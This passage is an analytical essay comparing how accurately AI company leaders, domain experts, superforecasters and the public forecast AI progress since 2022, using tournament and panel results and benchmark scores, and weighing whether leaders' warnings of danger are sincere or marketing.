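During an earlier dispute about Kurzweil, a reader proposed exposing such words by showing some graders the prediction and others its opposite, without saying who made it. If 70% of the first group agree that adoption was modest and 60% of the second agree that it was not, the total is 130%, so at least some graders must be agreeing with whatever they read. The prediction is then too vague to earn anyone credit.

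## Artificial intelligence: company leaders, researchers and neutral forecasters since 2022

Unlike Luu's audits of pundits, studies of AI forecasts have several comparison groups. Since 2022, researchers have put the same precisely worded questions to AI specialists, company staff, the general public and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments but usually no special knowledge of the field. We now know some of the outcomes, so we can check whether the people with the most to gain from AI were the least accurate about it.

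### The argument from self-interest

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that companies and investors hype AI to make money and gain power over workers. They consider talk of superhuman AI part of that hype. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a milder view in *AI Snake Oil*. They think some kinds of AI work well and others hardly work at all. They also distrust the people making the forecasts, and write that industry leaders "don't have a good track record of predicting AI developments" (quoted in jsr6720, *AI Hype machine*).

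Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. While OpenAI needed to raise money, he had an incentive to talk up scaling, the idea that models keep improving as companies train them with more data and computing power. He later founded a start-up that had much less money and began saying that training data was running out. They suggest that he now needed investors to believe a small company could compete.

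They may be right about Sutskever, but a financial motive would explain either statement, so it can't help a listener decide which to believe. Sutskever may also have changed his mind. The claim about track records is easier to test. If track records justify discounting what company leaders say, the leaders' forecasts should have been worse than those of people with less to gain.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

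In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The table gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

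| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI progressed faster than either group expected, but the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two groups' probabilities:

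2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

The results would then be 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. But the same improvements in language models raised all four scores. If we treat the scores as a single result, the ratio is only between 2 and 4. The right ratio is probably somewhere between these two estimates.

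Participants in the tournament also predicted the cost of green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, and how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

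In all six cases, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Greenpeace's general optimism about renewable energy similarly led to accurate forecasts for solar panels but inaccurate ones for wave power. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate.

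Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or things that change slowly. Superforecasters may have built their records partly by expecting little change, a habit that suits most questions about politics but not a technology that is improving quickly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

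### Industry staff and everyone else

In June 2025 the Institute began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month. According to *Introducing LEAP*, its experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry workers, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that each question has detailed rules for deciding the answer, and that participants earn more if they forecast accurately. Narayanan co-wrote the paper, so the test doesn't come only from people who believe the hype.

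AI industry staff, economists and other expert groups made very similar forecasts about AI progress. If working in AI made people too optimistic about it, industry staff should have expected faster progress than economists did. Researchers compared each pair of groups on each question, and 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone.

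This is good evidence against the idea that anyone with a job in AI will exaggerate, but it says less about the leading companies. Only 20 of the 76 industry staff worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Four groups make six pairs, so half of the comparisons didn't involve industry staff at all, and groups of about 70 people are too small to reveal modest differences. Those who took part may also be unusual. Fewer than one in twenty of the industry professionals on the researchers' lists joined, compared with about one in nine policy researchers. (Murphy and colleagues adjusted for who responded, and their main results didn't change.)

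The panel did disagree with the heads of the companies, several of whom were predicting human-level or superhuman AI before 2030. Panelists read a description of rapid progress, in which AI does years of research in days and outcompetes any human software engineer. The average expert expected only 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that this description fitted the world best. (The Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after readers pointed out that an expected share of votes isn't a probability.)

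The leaders' public statements were therefore much bolder than the private forecasts of people in their own industry. Stock analysts showed a similar gap between their public recommendations and their earnings forecasts, and the recommendations were less reliable.

### The panel's forecasts against the results

So far, bolder claims about what AI can do have been more accurate than cautious ones. FrontierMath is a set of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of hard programming problems. The evaluation group METR measures AI's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for software tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate.

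| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | Experts: 75% by the end of 2030; public: 50% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems | Experts: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
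| Work done with AI's help | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

These figures are medians, and panelists disagreed widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the programming test by 2030.

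Some of the results are less certain than they look. The 33% on the programming test was five problems out of 15, as one reader of the Institute's report pointed out, so a little luck could have changed the score a lot. FrontierMath's makers released an update in June 2026, between the forecasts and the latest score, that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If some of these errors had made correct answers count as wrong, fixing them would have raised the scores. But AI had already reached 40% before the update, above the 32% that Todd, a panel member who was more optimistic than most, had forecast for the end of 2026.

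Mathematics produced the largest errors. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for each of seven famous problems, called the Millennium Prize problems, of which people had solved only one. Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, the median expert on the panel gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). A year later, according to Todd, AI solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

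A forecast of 60% by 2040 correctly rated the event more likely than not, though few of the people who gave it can have expected it within a year. Todd gave the event a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and calls his estimate "woefully off". Other AI researchers were even further off. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 of them when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind, and their median answer was about 2054, roughly 29 years away. AI solved one 21 months after the survey.

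AI researchers haven't always underestimated the pace of progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a 2016 survey in which 352 of them estimated when AI would reach various milestones. Six of the dates were too early and six too late, and only one result fell outside the range in which the researchers had 90% confidence. The exception was the video game *Angry Birds*, at which they had expected AI to beat people. This good record was a poor guide to the accuracy of their forecasts in the next period, when progress sped up.

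The Institute promised to compare the accuracy of its expert groups, but it doesn't seem to have published the results. Large differences are unlikely on questions like those in the table, because the groups gave such similar answers. If industry staff and economists both expected 75% in 2030, they were wrong by the same amount.

### Who changed their minds

The superforecasters have since changed their forecasts more than the experts have. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between them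 roughly halved.

On some questions, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. They expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030. Both groups give an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, by a definition that requires it to outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If that happens, the superforecasters' median date is 2047 and the experts' is 2050.

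Tetlock's foxes also adjusted their views more than hedgehogs did when events surprised them. But the new forecasts may still underestimate the pace of AI progress. Panelists answered between April 20 and May 11, and before the survey closed, METR announced a time horizon close to what they expected for the end of the year.

Even superforecasters aren't entirely neutral about AI, because AI might replace them. Good Judgment, a company that sells their forecasts, has objected to the Institute's summary of when AI will match superforecasters. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the company argues that the summary differs greatly from the full report. It may be right, and anyone can compare the two documents, but it has the kind of stake that people usually look for in AI companies.

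### Todd's ranking

In October 2026, Todd compared how accurate these groups had been over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and their error was slight. He wrote that when they said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to 18.

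Todd has a stake in this conclusion. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on the risks of AI, and in March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Critics accused him of falling for the hype. He admits to several bad forecasts, but most of them underestimated the pace of progress, which supports his main argument. His comparison doesn't depend much on his word, though, because the panel's forecasts and the benchmark scores are public.

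Other people who expected fast progress also did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey that attracted mostly junior AI professionals who expected advanced AI soon. They predicted that the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 would be 40%, and it was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, they expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. Their largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where their forecast was 20 points too low. Their belief in fast progress didn't make them too optimistic, at least about the next 12 months.

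Some forecasting errors can be explained without reference to motive. Todd attributes his own to how he read the trend. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue, so he guessed halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that rose from 2% to 4% will later rise from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, but people tend to expect it to rise from 10% to only 12%. The International Energy Agency made a similar mistake about solar panels when it expected yearly installations to stay flat.

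But the ranking mostly covers what AI can do in tests, where progress has been fastest, so it favours whoever made the boldest forecasts. The economy has changed much less. Like most forecasters, Todd expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI would spread through the economy slowly even if its abilities grew quickly, and so far that part of their view has held up well. AI companies' revenue is an exception. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, forecast that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

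Believers have also done badly outside their own subject. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews two sets of forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the work on *AI 2027*. In 2021 he correctly predicted that chatbots would turn into agents and that companies would shape what chatbots say about their feelings. He also predicted a large surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, which didn't happen. *AI 2027* forecast that China would centralize its AI companies by mid-2026, but they still compete with one another. Kokotajlo's views on AI helped him forecast the technology, but did little to help him forecast how people would respond to it.

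### What the company leaders said

The ranking's evidence is weakest for company leaders, because they didn't answer the panel's questions. They chose what to predict and how to word it, and anyone who scores them has to choose which remarks to count. The next table uses dated statements that *Introducing LEAP* and the other sources in this section single out.

| Who and when | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
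|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), December 2024 | "Increasingly likely" that AI will be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), for 2025 | AI agents join the workforce | Marked as missed, though it depends on the definition |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AGI "probably" before January 2029 | Open |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | Open |
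| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployment could reach 10% to 20% in one to five years | Open |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), August 2025 | AGI "maybe in the next five to 10 years" | Open |

Every forecast in the table whose date has passed was too early. Amodei's claim about code was clearly wrong. In September 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, estimated in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* that AI was generating about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use. He had said in March that he would bet against Amodei, but that he couldn't see how Anthropic would benefit from such a claim.

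AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 prominent predictions about AI, of which five had come due by September. It counts one as correct, the gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, and four as missed, including Musk's, Altman's on agents and Amodei's on code. This record looks much worse than Todd's verdict but is compatible with it, because a strict scorecard counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, while someone measuring the delay would consider it a small error. The site also selects the "loudest" predictions, so it probably includes more wild ones than a random sample would.

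Todd's rule, which multiplies a leader's waiting time by between one and three, is much less helpful for more distant dates. For Amodei's code forecast, with its six-month wait, the rule gives September 2026 at the latest. But when he spoke in January 2025, the end of 2027 was almost three years away, so the rule gives a range from then to late 2033. Someone deciding what to study or how to invest might choose very differently depending on which end of that range they believed. The rule also comes from a period in which progress sped up, and leaders' dates would have looked worse if progress had slowed down.

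The company leaders all gain when people believe in AI, so this shared motive can't explain why their dates for something like human-level AI range from the end of 2025 to 2035. Musk was also the most overoptimistic of the self-driving car executives, so his record would have been more useful to a listener than his position as the head of an AI company.

In 2025, neutral forecasters generally expected slower progress on benchmarks and mathematics than occurred, while the leaders' dates for code and agents, taken literally, were too early. The neutral forecasters' errors were sometimes proportionally larger. The median expert expected AI to take more than five years to score 75% on FrontierMath, but it passed that score in just over a year.

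### Are warnings of danger a form of marketing?

AI company leaders also say that their products might be catastrophically dangerous, and some critics think these warnings are really advertising. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology but treats its effects as harmful rather than beneficial. He was thinking mainly of academics and journalists, but people now use the word for companies' own warnings too.

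The critics argue that saying AI could end the world makes it sound powerful, and therefore worth investing in. Talk of catastrophe can also draw attention away from present harms, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. A company that calls for strict rules may expect to help write them, or to afford compliance more easily than smaller rivals can. Bender and Hanna think people who fear superhuman AI and people who long for it share the same exaggerated view of the technology.

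Defenders of the companies reply that drugmakers and airlines don't advertise by saying they might kill everyone. Warnings can bring regulation, lawsuits and unhappy staff. People with little to sell are worried too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* found that both the experts and the superforecasters on its panel think a major AI-driven harm event is more likely than not by 2050. This makes it harder to dismiss concern as marketing. But such an event could be far smaller than the extinction some company leaders warn of, so the finding doesn't support their strongest claims.

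A frightened executive and a cynical one would be about equally likely to give these warnings, so the warnings can't show whether the alarm is sincere. We need evidence that would be more common if it were.

Private messages are one source of evidence, as they were for Henry Blodget's stock ratings. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public an email from May 2015, months before the company existed, in which Altman told him that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should do it first. Altman also called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence on his blog that year. His private and public statements agreed, and OpenAI had no products yet for them to advertise. However, Musk was a rich potential backer who was known to fear AI, so Altman had a reason to please him even in a private email.

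Companies' actions are also evidence of whether they believe their own warnings. Suppose a company that sincerely feared its technology would have a 40% chance of delaying a valuable product for safety reasons, and one that only pretended to would have a 10% chance. A delay would then raise a listener's confidence in the company's sincerity from 50% to 80%. Anthropic says it held back its first chatbot in 2022, which let OpenAI's ChatGPT reach the public first. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models on the live internet because of "significant risks". We don't know how much this cost the company, and it might have done the same to avoid legal trouble.

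Other actions cast doubt on the companies' sincerity. In 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to regulate AI, but a year later OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the largest developers, saying that such rules should come from the federal government. A company could take that position sincerely, or to get credit for supporting regulation without having to obey any.

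Employees who resign give up more than companies that issue warnings. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he believed refusing would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former staff keep their shares. Kokotajlo had published his first detailed forecasts before he joined the company, so his job can't have created his belief in rapid progress. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the technology's dangers.

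Resignations are good evidence that these people meant what they said, but they are not evidence of what the remaining executives believe. Employees' sincere fears could also be useful publicity for a company. Critics of the alarm have made sacrifices too. Hanna resigned from Google in 2022 over its treatment of its workers and critics, and now argues that fears like Hinton's are part of the hype.

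We can't yet tell from forecasting records which of them is right about the danger. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was. In 2016, Hinton wrongly predicted that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, and said that hospitals should therefore stop training them. AI Forecast Ledger also lists this well-known error.
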